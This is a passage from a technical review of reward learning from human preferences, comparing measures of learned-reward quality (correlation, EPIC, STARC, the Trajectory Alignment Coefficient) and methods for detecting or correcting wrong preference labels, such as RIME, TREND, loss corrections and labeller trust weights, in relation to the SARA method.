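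Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that, on data full of expert behaviour, a high-quality Bradley-Terry reward can train better policies than the simulator's true reward. The true reward, whose correlation with itself is 1, did score only 80.8 on hopper-medium-expert. But if a reward with a correlation of −0.09 counts as high-quality, correlation cannot be a good measure of quality. Chance and imitation of the recorded experts are simpler explanations for the mismatch.

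### Two rewards that mislead the measure

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a learned reward's correlation with the true reward can be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor in four steps, and the true reward is given only on arrival (0, 0, 0, 1). A learned reward gives 1 for progress at each of the first three steps and −2 on arrival (1, 1, 1, −2). Both add up to 1, but at each step the learned reward equals 1 minus three times the true one, so the correlation is −1.

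These rewards differ only by *potential-based shaping*, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Here it is 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the four positions along the corridor and 0 after arrival, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The additions are therefore 1, 1, 1 and −3. Over a whole walk they cancel, whatever route the robot takes, so the best policy stays the same. Human labels could plausibly lead to a reward of this kind, because people tend to favour progress even in clips that stop short of the goal.

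Conversely, a reward can correlate perfectly with the true reward and still favor a different policy, because correlation ignores added constants. A skilled hopper earns about 3 points per step, or 3,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, while one that falls after ten steps earns about 30. Subtracting 4 from every reward leaves the correlation with the original at exactly 1, but the skilled hopper now earns −1,000 and the one that falls earns −10, so falling at once becomes the best policy. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would be harmless because it would lower every policy's discounted return equally.

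### The choice of steps

A correlation also depends on which steps are in the dataset. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared the two rewards with EPIC, a distance based on Pearson correlation. The distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.999 on steps from a randomly moving agent, which rarely reaches the spot, but only 0.68 on a mixture of random and expert steps, which covers more of the maze. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

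Datasets that mix two levels of skill can have the reverse effect and make a crude reward look good. Suppose half of the steps come from an expert and earn, on average, two standard deviations more than the other half, with the standard deviation measured within each half. A reward of 1 for every expert step and 0 for every other step then has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward, although it can't distinguish better steps from worse ones within either half. This might contribute to SARA's high correlations on walker2d-medium-expert, since its encoder learns to separate groups.

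On other data, scoring single steps may understate how much SARA has learned. A hopper's speed rises and falls within each hop, but SARA encodes the whole trajectory so far, so its reward may change slowly. That reward could rank trajectories well and still miss most of the variation from step to step.

### Other ways to compare rewards

Several other measures avoid some of these problems. The table shows their results for the shaped corridor reward and for the hopper reward with 4 subtracted from every step.

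| Measure | Shaped reward, equally good | Shifted reward, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson or rank correlation of steps | −1 | 1, so it misses the harm |
| Correlation of totals over equal-length clips | Depends on where clips start and end | 1, so it misses the harm |
| Correlation of totals over whole episodes | Unaffected if starts and ends are fixed | Can detect the harm if episodes differ in length |
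| EPIC distance | 0 | 0, unless the comparison includes the state after a fall |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Unaffected if compared episodes start alike | Can detect the harm if people compare whole episodes |

*Rank correlation* uses only the order of the rewards. If the true rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 100 and the learned ones are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.79. Rank correlation therefore does not detect when wrong labels compress the gaps between rewards in a Bradley-Terry model, although the size of those gaps affects the total reward that an agent maximises.

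*Correlating totals* is closer to what the agent maximises. Shaping changes a trajectory's total only through its first and last states, so it doesn't affect the correlation if those are fixed. If starting states vary, shaping can give the correlation almost any value. In a simple task with varying starts, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. Preference clips usually start and end in the middle of a recording, so shaping can also distort the correlation between their totals.

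### EPIC and its successors

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes shaping before it compares anything. It first replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the action and next state are drawn independently at random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. Shaping that raises the reward for entering a state lowers the reward for leaving it by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel. The last term removes any constant offset. EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

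Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, provided the comparison covers the steps the resulting policies take. The distances also predicted returns in their maze. A reward learned from simulated preferences had a distance of 0.06, and agents trained on it scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 scored with the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.40 and 0.89, and their agents scored −27 and −31. The ranking was similar after the experimenters moved the maze's wall.

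EPIC is harder to apply to SARA. EPIC draws states independently, which creates impossible steps, such as a hopper that is upright one moment and lying down the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such steps because they were never trained on them. The rewards of SARA and the Preference Transformer also depend on the whole trajectory so far, and a randomly drawn state has no matching history.

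Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use possible steps instead. One version of their method replaces the reward with the average of

$$R(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')$$

over the states that can follow, where $V(s)$ is the expected return of some fixed policy from state $s$. Shaping cancels here too. They prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from both above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, against 0.78 for EPIC.

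Estimating the distance is difficult in continuous environments like the hopper's. Skalse and colleagues estimated it for the Reacher arm. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 from the true reward, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. They ranked the three rewards correctly, but they could not show that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

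### Agreement with human rankings

All the measures so far need a true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, compares a reward directly with human preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only under the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

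In their example, a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this risky drive above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. A person with that preference agrees with the reward on the other five of the six pairs formed by the safe drive, the parked car, the crash and the risky drive, so the TAC is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

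Some researchers also compute the coefficient against a true reward instead of a person's judgments. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports it for trajectories from training, and the best method varies by task. On a running robot, PEBBLE's reward scored 0.88 and the paper's method 0.60. On a humanoid learning to stand, PEBBLE scored 0.35 and the paper's method 0.63.

### Do better scores mean better policies?

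Two small experiments suggest that TAC helps people choose and design rewards. In the 2025 study, eleven practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time without the TAC score and 93 percent with it. The "expert" ranking behind the score came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human error.

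The second experiment used human labels. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked eleven practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target 63 percent of the time if the designer had seen the TAC, and 20 percent otherwise. The two groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

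Such a score may need many comparisons to be reliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write reward functions for a driving game, then trained an agent on each. A model that can process video judged which agents drove better. A reward's TAC before training predicted these judgements comfortably better than chance only when it was based on about 100 or more preferences. Most of SARA's datasets contain 100 labelled pairs in total.

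Ma and colleagues also tested a measure similar to Rajaram and colleagues', correlating each generated reward with an expert-designed one that had produced a superhuman driver. Closeness to the expert's reward had almost no relation to the agent's finishing place (a correlation of −0.18). Several generated rewards trained agents that beat the agent trained on the expert's reward, so a reward could do well without resembling the expert's.

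Research on language models gives another reason why agreement alone does not predict policy quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a chatbot arbitrarily slowly. This happens if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the chatbot is likely to produce, because training relies on the differences between those rewards. A robot's reward could similarly correlate well with the true reward over a varied dataset while barely separating the actions a policy is choosing between. The proof covers a different training method from IQL, which learns from recorded data, so the size of the effect under IQL is unknown.

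The choice of test data also matters for chatbots. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared the accuracy of reward models with the improvement of the chatbots trained with them. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted the improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test set.

### Planting a known criterion

Experimenters can avoid doubt about what labellers wanted by choosing the criterion in advance. Rajaram and colleagues chose counterclockwise movement for their Reacher experiment. After training, they split the movements by label and target position and compared the latent vectors of the resulting groups. The encoder had learned where the two sets overlapped and where they diverged, although it never received the target position as a separate input.

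Correlation with the task reward would have counted against SARA in this experiment, because that reward does not include the planted preference. The experiment instead checked which way the trained arm turned, which is a better test of whether SARA learned the criterion. However, it used no deliberately wrong labels and did not compare SARA with another method, so it does not show that SARA recovers a criterion more reliably than a Bradley-Terry model.

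Muslimani and colleagues ran a similar test with a rival method in the Gran Turismo game. They labelled recordings to favour either aggressive or timid driving, then trained some reward models with a smooth version of the TAC as the loss and others with standard cross-entropy. With the TAC-based loss, agents trained for aggression collided more, left the track more and attempted more overtakes than agents trained for timidity. The aggressive agents also left the track more than those trained for aggression with cross-entropy. The researchers had selected policies using the same kinds of measurement, which probably exaggerated the contrast between styles, but they applied the same selection to both losses. Repeating such a test with SARA and flipped labels would directly measure how well SARA recovers a hidden criterion.

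### Evaluation without a true reward

Outside a simulator there is usually no true reward, but an evaluator can set aside some human labels before fitting the reward model. If there are no ties, the TAC on these labels is twice the share of correct predictions, minus 1. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the expected TAC is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20 percent of labels wrong, a reward that matched the labellers' intentions perfectly would score about 0.6, but better rewards would still tend to score higher than worse ones. The evaluator can estimate $\varepsilon$ by asking people to judge some pairs twice.

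The TAC is imprecise on small test sets. With 20 held-out labels and 70 percent correct predictions, its standard error is about 0.2. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using recordings of varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, scores from 12 well-chosen trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. Comparing whole episodes as well as short clips would help reveal a reward that encourages early falls.

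Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other. If several methods or datasets lead to similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. The agreement is stronger evidence if the labels came from different people, because methods trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes. An evaluator with enough money could also fit one reward to a much larger set of human labels and use it as the reference for methods trained on only a few hundred.

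Finally, people can judge what the trained policy does. Optimising a reward takes the agent to situations that were rare in the original data, where an error like Mirage causes harm. Showing labellers clips of the new policy mixed with older recordings, without telling them which is which, would test the reward in those situations. In the maze, the new clips would show an agent waiting at the wrong spot.

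## Can wrong labels be detected and removed?

A reward model can detect many wrong labels, but only when one clip is clearly better and the model already ranks most pairs correctly. Methods based on this idea keep the Bradley-Terry model and clean its labels or give them less weight, whereas SARA drops the pairings. In simulations, some of these methods still work when 30 or 40 percent of labels are wrong. Most need something that SARA doesn't, such as new labels during training, demonstrations, the labellers' identities or a known error rate.

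### Labels that the model contradicts

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before individual mistakes. If most labels are right, those that still conflict with a partly trained reward model's predictions are therefore suspect. Suppose the model gives $\sigma^1$ a 95 percent chance of beating $\sigma^0$. A label favouring $\sigma^1$ then has a loss of 0.05, while one favouring $\sigma^0$ has a loss of 3.0. Small-loss selection keeps the first label and discards or reverses the second.

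However, a contradicted label may be an honest guess between two similar clips. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on telling guesses from flips. Suppose someone has reversed a random half of the labels, and a test knows the true gap in reward $D$ for every pair. Even the best test then misjudges a label with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|D|}},$$

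which is 27 percent at a gap of 1 and 5 percent at a gap of 3. If only a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed, contradictions are less suspicious. By Bayes' rule, a contradicted label is more likely to be a flip than a guess only if the gap exceeds $\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, or 1.39 when $\varepsilon$ is 20 percent.

Removing every label that favors the lower-reward clip distorts the learned rewards, because some of those labels are not accidental errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two clips' rewards differ by 1, people who make no accidental errors still choose the lower-reward clip 27 percent of the time. Those answers keep the fitted gap at 1. If a filter deletes them, all the remaining answers favor the same clip, and training widens the gap without limit.

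### Dropping a fixed share

Adaptive denoising training is the simplest filter. At training step $t$ it ignores the comparisons with the largest losses, up to a share of

$$\min(\gamma t,\ \tau_{\max}).$$

Rajaram and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.003$ and $\tau_{\max} = 0.3$ when they added this filter to the Preference Transformer. The share of rejected labels grows from zero to 30 percent over the first 100 steps, which gives the model time to learn before it rejects many of them.

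No fixed discard share suits every error rate. If 40 of 100 labels are wrong, a filter that discards 30 leaves at least 10 wrong labels among the remaining 70. If only 10 are wrong, the same filter discards at least 20 correct ones. It also tends to discard neutral pairs before pairs whose labels the model agrees with, because an "equal" label always has a loss of at least 0.69, which is higher than the loss of any label the model agrees with.

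### RIME's moving threshold

*RIME*, the 2024 method built on PEBBLE, sets its cutoff by how well the model currently fits the labels. It measures the mismatch between a label and the model's prediction by KL divergence, which is how far apart two probability distributions are. This equals the cross-entropy loss for a clear label and is 0.69 less than that loss for an "equal" label, so the mismatch for an "equal" label is zero when the model predicts the same total reward for both segments.

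Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives the true winner a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the loser. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, correct labels have losses below 0.1 and wrong ones have losses above 2.35, so they are easy to separate. The two ranges meet when $\rho$ reaches 0.69, which is the loss of any clear label on a pair where the model assigns equal probabilities to both options. The argument therefore works poorly for near-ties.

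In practice, nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME takes $\rho$ to be the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the previous update. Its threshold is

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\alpha = 0.5$, $s_{\text{KL}}$ is the standard deviation of the divergences, and $\beta_t$ falls steadily from 3 to 1. The last term adds tolerance early on, because new clips show unfamiliar behaviour and even correct labels may then surprise the model.

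At each training step, RIME sorts the labels into three groups:

- It trains on labels whose divergence is below $\tau_{\text{lower}}$.
- It reverses labels above a second, fixed threshold of $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9, and trains on the reversed versions. At that point the model gives the recorded winner less than one chance in a thousand.
- It leaves out the labels in between.

A filter like this can make mistakes early, when the reward model has had almost no training. RIME therefore trains the reward model during PEBBLE's initial exploration phase to predict an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the model does not start from random weights when the first labels arrive. This warm start also helps the policy keep its early skills when the learned reward replaces the artificial one.

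The next table compares RIME with other remedies when the experimenters flipped 30 percent of a simulated labeller's answers. All the methods build on PEBBLE. Scores are out of roughly 1,000 for the walking tasks and are success rates in percent for the others. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Method | Two-legged walker, 1,000 labels | Four-legged robot, 4,000 | Button press, 20,000 | Hammer, 80,000 |
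|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Softened labels (0.95 and 0.05) | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute error as the loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

RIME did best on every task, although adaptive denoising came close on two of them. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for RIME on the hammer task.

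RIME needs many labels to work at this error rate. With 2,000 labels on the four-legged robot, it scored 117, no better than the 125 that PEBBLE scored without a filter. On the hammer task, it succeeded 2 percent of the time with 20,000 labels and 59 percent with 80,000. Without the warm start, the thresholds raised the walker's score only from 431 to 457. On the button task, with 20 times as many labels, they raised success from 22 to 65 percent. A filter like this might therefore work poorly with SARA's 100 to 500 pairs.

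A small test with people was more encouraging. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for teaching the hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of the labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME taught the hopper to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If errors had been equally likely on every comparison, the 100 labels would have been worth about four clean ones. The students therefore probably either erred mostly on near-ties or sometimes applied a reasonable standard that differed from the experts' formula.

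### Three models that check one another

A model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its mistakes, because a wrong label that it has memorised has a small loss and passes the filter. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by training three reward models with different starting weights and data orders. In each batch, the first model picks the 60 percent of comparisons on which it has the smallest loss, and the second model trains on them. The second picks for the third, and the third for the first.

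TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy first learns to imitate them, so it produces more useful clips for comparison than random exploration would. It keeps imitating them during reinforcement learning, so part of its training signal contains no label errors.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on three robot-arm tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on each. On the button task, PEBBLE failed completely at that error rate. Adding the three-model selection to PEBBLE raised success to about 40 percent, and also adding one demonstration raised it to about 90 percent. PEBBLE with only the demonstration did not do well, so both parts mattered.

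On the hammer task, about 80 percent of the selected labels were correct, up from 60 percent before selection. Out of 100 labels, selection would keep 48 correct and 12 wrong ones. By the rule of thumb for uniform noise, these 60 labels are equivalent to about 22 clean ones, up from about 4 for the original 100. The true gain is probably smaller, because the 12 remaining errors fit a reward model's predictions well enough to be selected, and such errors may share a pattern.

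Huang and colleagues also replaced the simulated labeller with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that can interpret images. Gemini got 36 percent of the drawer comparisons wrong, but TREND still succeeded about 90 percent of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and both TREND and the method without selection performed poorly, as any filter would when correct labels are not a majority.

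The best share of labels to keep depends on the error rate. Keeping 60 percent is ideal when 40 percent of labels are wrong, but it discards many correct labels when only 10 percent are wrong. Performance on the hammer task held up when the share was close to 60 percent and could fall when it was much higher or lower.

### Correcting the loss

Another approach keeps every label and changes the loss. Let $P$ be the model's probability that $\sigma^1$ wins. Uniform flips at a known rate $\varepsilon$ move the probability for the *recorded* label towards one half, so that label favours $\sigma^1$ with probability $P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)$.

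The direct correction fits $P_\varepsilon$ to the labels instead of $P$, so that $P$ itself no longer has to shrink to match them. Chowdhury and colleagues prefer a second correction, an unbiased loss:

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where $\ell(\text{recorded})$ is the ordinary loss for the label as recorded, and $\ell(\text{reversed})$ is the loss for the opposite label. Take totals of 3 and 2 again, with ordinary losses of 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. If $\varepsilon$ is 20 percent, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Four correct labels for every wrong one give an average of 0.31, exactly the ordinary loss of a correct label.

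The two corrections treat individual labels very differently. The table shows how hard a single label pushes on the reward gap when the error rate is 20 percent. Each cell gives the push from a correct label, then from a wrong one.

| Gap | Ordinary loss | Direct correction | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.18, 0.33 | 0.60, 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.38, 1.29 |
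| 5 | 0.007, 0.993 | 0.005, 0.020 | 0.34, 1.33 |

With the direct correction, a wrong label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on training, so the loss acts like a gradual filter. With the unbiased loss, the same label has a larger effect than it would without correction. Correct labels also keep widening the gap, however large it already is, and the two effects balance only on average over many labels. If each pair has one label, a flexible network can keep lowering the unbiased loss forever by widening every gap in the recorded direction, even when the label is wrong. The direct correction therefore seems safer for datasets as small as SARA's, although a network can still memorise wrong labels under it.

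Chowdhury and colleagues tested the unbiased loss on 10,000 comparisons of film reviews from a language model meant to write positive ones. They removed near-ties and then flipped 40 percent of the labels. Training directly on the preferences gave a final sentiment score of 0.99 out of 1 with the unbiased loss and 0.88 with the ordinary one. Fitting a reward model first and then using reinforcement learning gave 0.94 and 0.78. With clean labels, both methods scored 0.99.

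Softening the labels, by contrast, lowered the first score to 0.83. Label noise already shrinks the probabilities toward 50 percent, and softening, though often presented as a correction, shrinks them further. If a perfect labeller's answers are flipped 20 percent of the time, 80 percent of the labels favour the better segment, and softening by the same amount lowers the target to 68 percent.

### When the assumed error rate is wrong

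Both corrections depend on the error rate. Suppose the true rate is $\varepsilon$ but the experimenter assumes $\hat\varepsilon$. For a pair with many labels, the fitted probability's distance from one half is then the correct distance multiplied by

$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

Assuming that 10 percent of labels are wrong when 20 percent are turns a 90 percent preference into an 80 percent one, which is still too close to 50 percent. Assuming 20 percent when the true rate is 10 percent turns it into 103 percent, which is impossible, so training widens the reward gap between the two segments without limit. Overestimating the error rate therefore makes the model certain about preferences that are strong but not certain. Either mistake preserves the order of two directly compared segments as long as the assumed and true rates are both below 50 percent.

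People rarely know the true rate of wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5 to 20 percent covers most real annotation, but the repeated judgements and crowd labels discussed earlier imply rates of 15 to 29 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four rates on real chatbot comparisons and kept 10 percent, which gave the best accuracy on held-out data. If 20 labels from a set of 100 were held out, the standard error of that accuracy would be about 10 percentage points, which is too large to choose between rates reliably.

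A worse outcome is possible with the pen labels. The unbiased loss divides by zero at an error rate of 50 percent and reverses every label above that. An experimenter who used the rates of 55 and 60 percent from *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* would therefore train against the labellers' judgements, even if the labellers had carefully followed a standard different from the simulator's.

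### A separate weight for each comparison

A single error rate also cannot identify which labels are wrong. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested several losses for training chatbots directly on preferences, with up to 30 percent of labels flipped. Performance fell noticeably even with softened labels or the unbiased loss, although both slowed the decline. *PORT* (2026) sorts recent remedies into smoothing, filtering and reweighting, and several of them treat comparisons individually. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a separate flip probability for each comparison in the direct correction. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses a loss in which a flipped label's influence approaches zero as the model assigns that label a lower probability.

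Luo and colleagues give each comparison a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its recorded label as

$$w\,P(\text{recorded}) + (1-w)\,P(\text{reversed}).$$

A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 removes its influence and 0 reverses it. The method starts from an ordinary fit, then alternates between updating the weights and retraining the model. A penalty on low weights keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. It also divides each gap by the typical spread of gaps, because gaps grow during training and a fixed cutoff would flag more and more labels. RIME's fixed upper threshold may have this weakness.

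Luo and colleagues flipped 10 to 30 percent of the labels used to train a language model with the method. The model's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it exceeded the win rate of ordinary training on the original labels. Either the original labels contained errors that the method also corrected, or the weights prevented overconfidence in general. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for robot control with a few hundred labels.

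### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a labeller

Judging a label is easier if the same person gave many others. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one trust value $\alpha_k$ for each labeller $k$, together with a reward model that all labellers share. The probability that labeller $k$ prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_k\,(R_1 - R_0)\right)},$$

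where $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the segments' total learned rewards. Training raises the trust value of a labeller who usually agrees with the current rewards and moves it towards zero for one who answers at random. A labeller who consistently picks the worse segment gets a negative value, which inverts their answers. Such a labeller is as informative as a perfect one once the model knows to invert them, whereas random answers are worthless.

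Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone are not enough to tell which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that outputs zero everywhere. The first updates then follow the majority, and later updates reinforce this.

They checked this on artificial data with four labellers. With three reliable labellers and one who gave inverted answers, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs, compared with 36 percent of runs when the reward model started with large random outputs. With one reliable labeller and three inverted ones, it learned the reversed reward every time.

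They then tested robot control with four simulated labellers, one of whom gave inverted labels. No two labellers judged the same pair. On a task in which an arm sweeps an object into a hole, the new method succeeded about 85 percent of the time, RIME about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never. On the running task Cheetah, the new method scored about 800 and RIME at most 570. The new method's lead was smaller when the fourth labeller answered at random instead of inverting its labels. RIME was not designed for inverted labellers, so the tests that included one favour the new method.

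In another test, on the two-legged walker with 500 labels, two labellers were reliable and three answered at random. Replacing one of the random labellers with one whose answers were inverted raised the score from 263 to 533, as expected if inverted answers contain information.

Real labellers are unlikely to be wrong every time unless they have misread the instructions or mixed up the keys. People who value different things will agree on some pairs and disagree on others, and one trust value cannot describe that. The method may then discount a minority's reasonable standard as noise. It also needs enough labels from each person. If five people label 20 pairs each, that is barely enough to distinguish a labeller with a 10 percent error rate from one with 30 percent, even if the right answers are known. With a single labeller, the method reduces to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

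### What the methods need, compared with SARA

| Method | What it needs besides labels | Labels in its main tests |
|---|---|---|
| SARA | Nothing further, and the labels need not come in pairs | A fixed set |
| Adaptive denoising | A share to drop | A fixed set for SARA's baseline, new labels in *RIME* |
| RIME | An exploration phase and several threshold settings | New labels throughout training |
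| TREND | One to three demonstrations and a share to keep | New labels throughout training |
| Loss correction | An error rate below 50 percent | A fixed set |
| Trust values | Labeller identities and more reliable labellers than inverted ones | New labels throughout training |

All the cleaning methods also work only if the model cannot easily learn the errors as a pattern. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies errors that depend on what the clips look like. A network may learn these errors as easily as it learns correct labels.

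Rajaram and colleagues compared SARA with adaptive denoising but not with RIME. They explain that RIME repeatedly collects new labels from people while the policy trains, so adapting it to their fixed label set would not be straightforward. That is a fair reason to leave out the complete method, since its warm start depends on an exploration phase that offline learning does not have. But RIME's thresholds need only the model's losses on the existing labels, so they could be applied to a fixed set. RIME clearly outperformed adaptive denoising on the walker and hammer tasks, which suggests that even a partial version might be a stronger baseline, provided it works with so few labels.

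The loss corrections would be even easier to test. Rajaram and colleagues chose the flip rates, so they could have given the Preference Transformer the added error rate and fitted $P_\varepsilon$ without new labels or demonstrations. This would show how well a Bradley-Terry model can do when it is given the flip rate, information that SARA doesn't receive.

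## What happens when labelling errors follow a pattern?

Patterned errors can do much less harm than random ones, or much more, depending on which comparisons they affect. Reversing the order of two nearly equal clips does little harm. But a mistake that all the labellers share can teach a method the wrong criterion, no matter how many labels it gets. The published tests of SARA cover neither case because they only flip labels uniformly at random.

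People make more labelling errors on hard comparisons than on easy ones. Mu and colleagues asked labellers to compare clips whose returns differed by a small, medium or large amount. The larger the difference, the more often people chose one clip over the other, and the more often their choice matched the true reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that uniform label flips corrupt easy and hard comparisons alike.

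Errors can also depend on who is labelling and when. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits labelling error into parts due to the item, the labeller and the circumstances. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in labellers' state as they work might distort their labels, possibly in the same direction for several people at once.

### Errors that depend on the clips

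Li, Kethireddy and Das brought this question to robot control in January 2026, in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. A script always prefers the segment with the higher true reward, and the experimenters then flip some of its labels. Under feature-dependent noise, the flip probability $N$ varies with the pair:

- For *similar trajectories*, $N = \min(1,\ 1/d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two lists of recorded numbers. A distance of 2 gives a flip probability of one quarter. A second version measures the distance between latent vectors from an encoder that learned to compress trajectories and reconstruct them.
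- For *large movements*, $N = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{sign}(\Delta)\,\log(1+|\Delta|)\big)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in average torque between the segments.
- For *close predicted rewards*, $N = 1$ if the current reward model predicts a gap smaller than a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set so that the chosen share of labels gets flipped.
- For *mixtures*, each pair gets a score of $\alpha \times (\text{similarity or movement score}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{closeness of predicted rewards})$, and the flips go to the highest-scoring pairs.

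The movement formula cannot be the whole rule for flipping labels. It gives a flip probability of two thirds when $\Delta$ is 1 and one third when $\Delta$ is −1, so it flips half of all labels on average if the segments come in random order. The experimenters must have used something else to hold the error rate at 10 to 40 percent.

The experiments used three simulated robots: the two-legged Walker, the running HalfCheetah and the four-legged Quadruped. The main method was RIME, which filters out labels that strongly contradict its reward model. It received 1,000 labels each for Walker and HalfCheetah, and 4,000 for Quadruped. The table gives average returns over five runs at error rates of 10 and 40 percent.

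| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (uniform) | 848 → 120 | 652 → 309 | 575 → 102 |
| Similar trajectories, raw distance | 777 → 360 | 585 → 270 | 443 → 89 |
| Similar trajectories, latent vectors | 884 → 94 | 601 → 212 | 402 → 130 |
| Large movements | 905 → 271 | 642 → 114 | 568 → 107 |
| Close predicted rewards | 918 → 113 | 550 → 2 | 460 → 120 |
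| Mixture with raw distance | 762 → 170 | 562 → 0 | 326 → 91 |
| Mixture with latent vectors | 829 → 84 | 569 → 251 | 523 → 120 |
| Mixture with movements | 728 → 90 | 522 → 79 | 478 → 58 |

Patterned errors did the most harm on HalfCheetah. With 40 percent of labels wrong, RIME scored 308.5 under uniform errors, 2.2 when the errors fell on close predicted rewards and 0.04 under the mixture with raw distance. The standard deviation of the uniform runs was about 100, so chance does not explain the drop. On Walker, however, RIME scored higher when the errors fell on trajectories that were close in raw distance (359.9) than under uniform errors (119.7).

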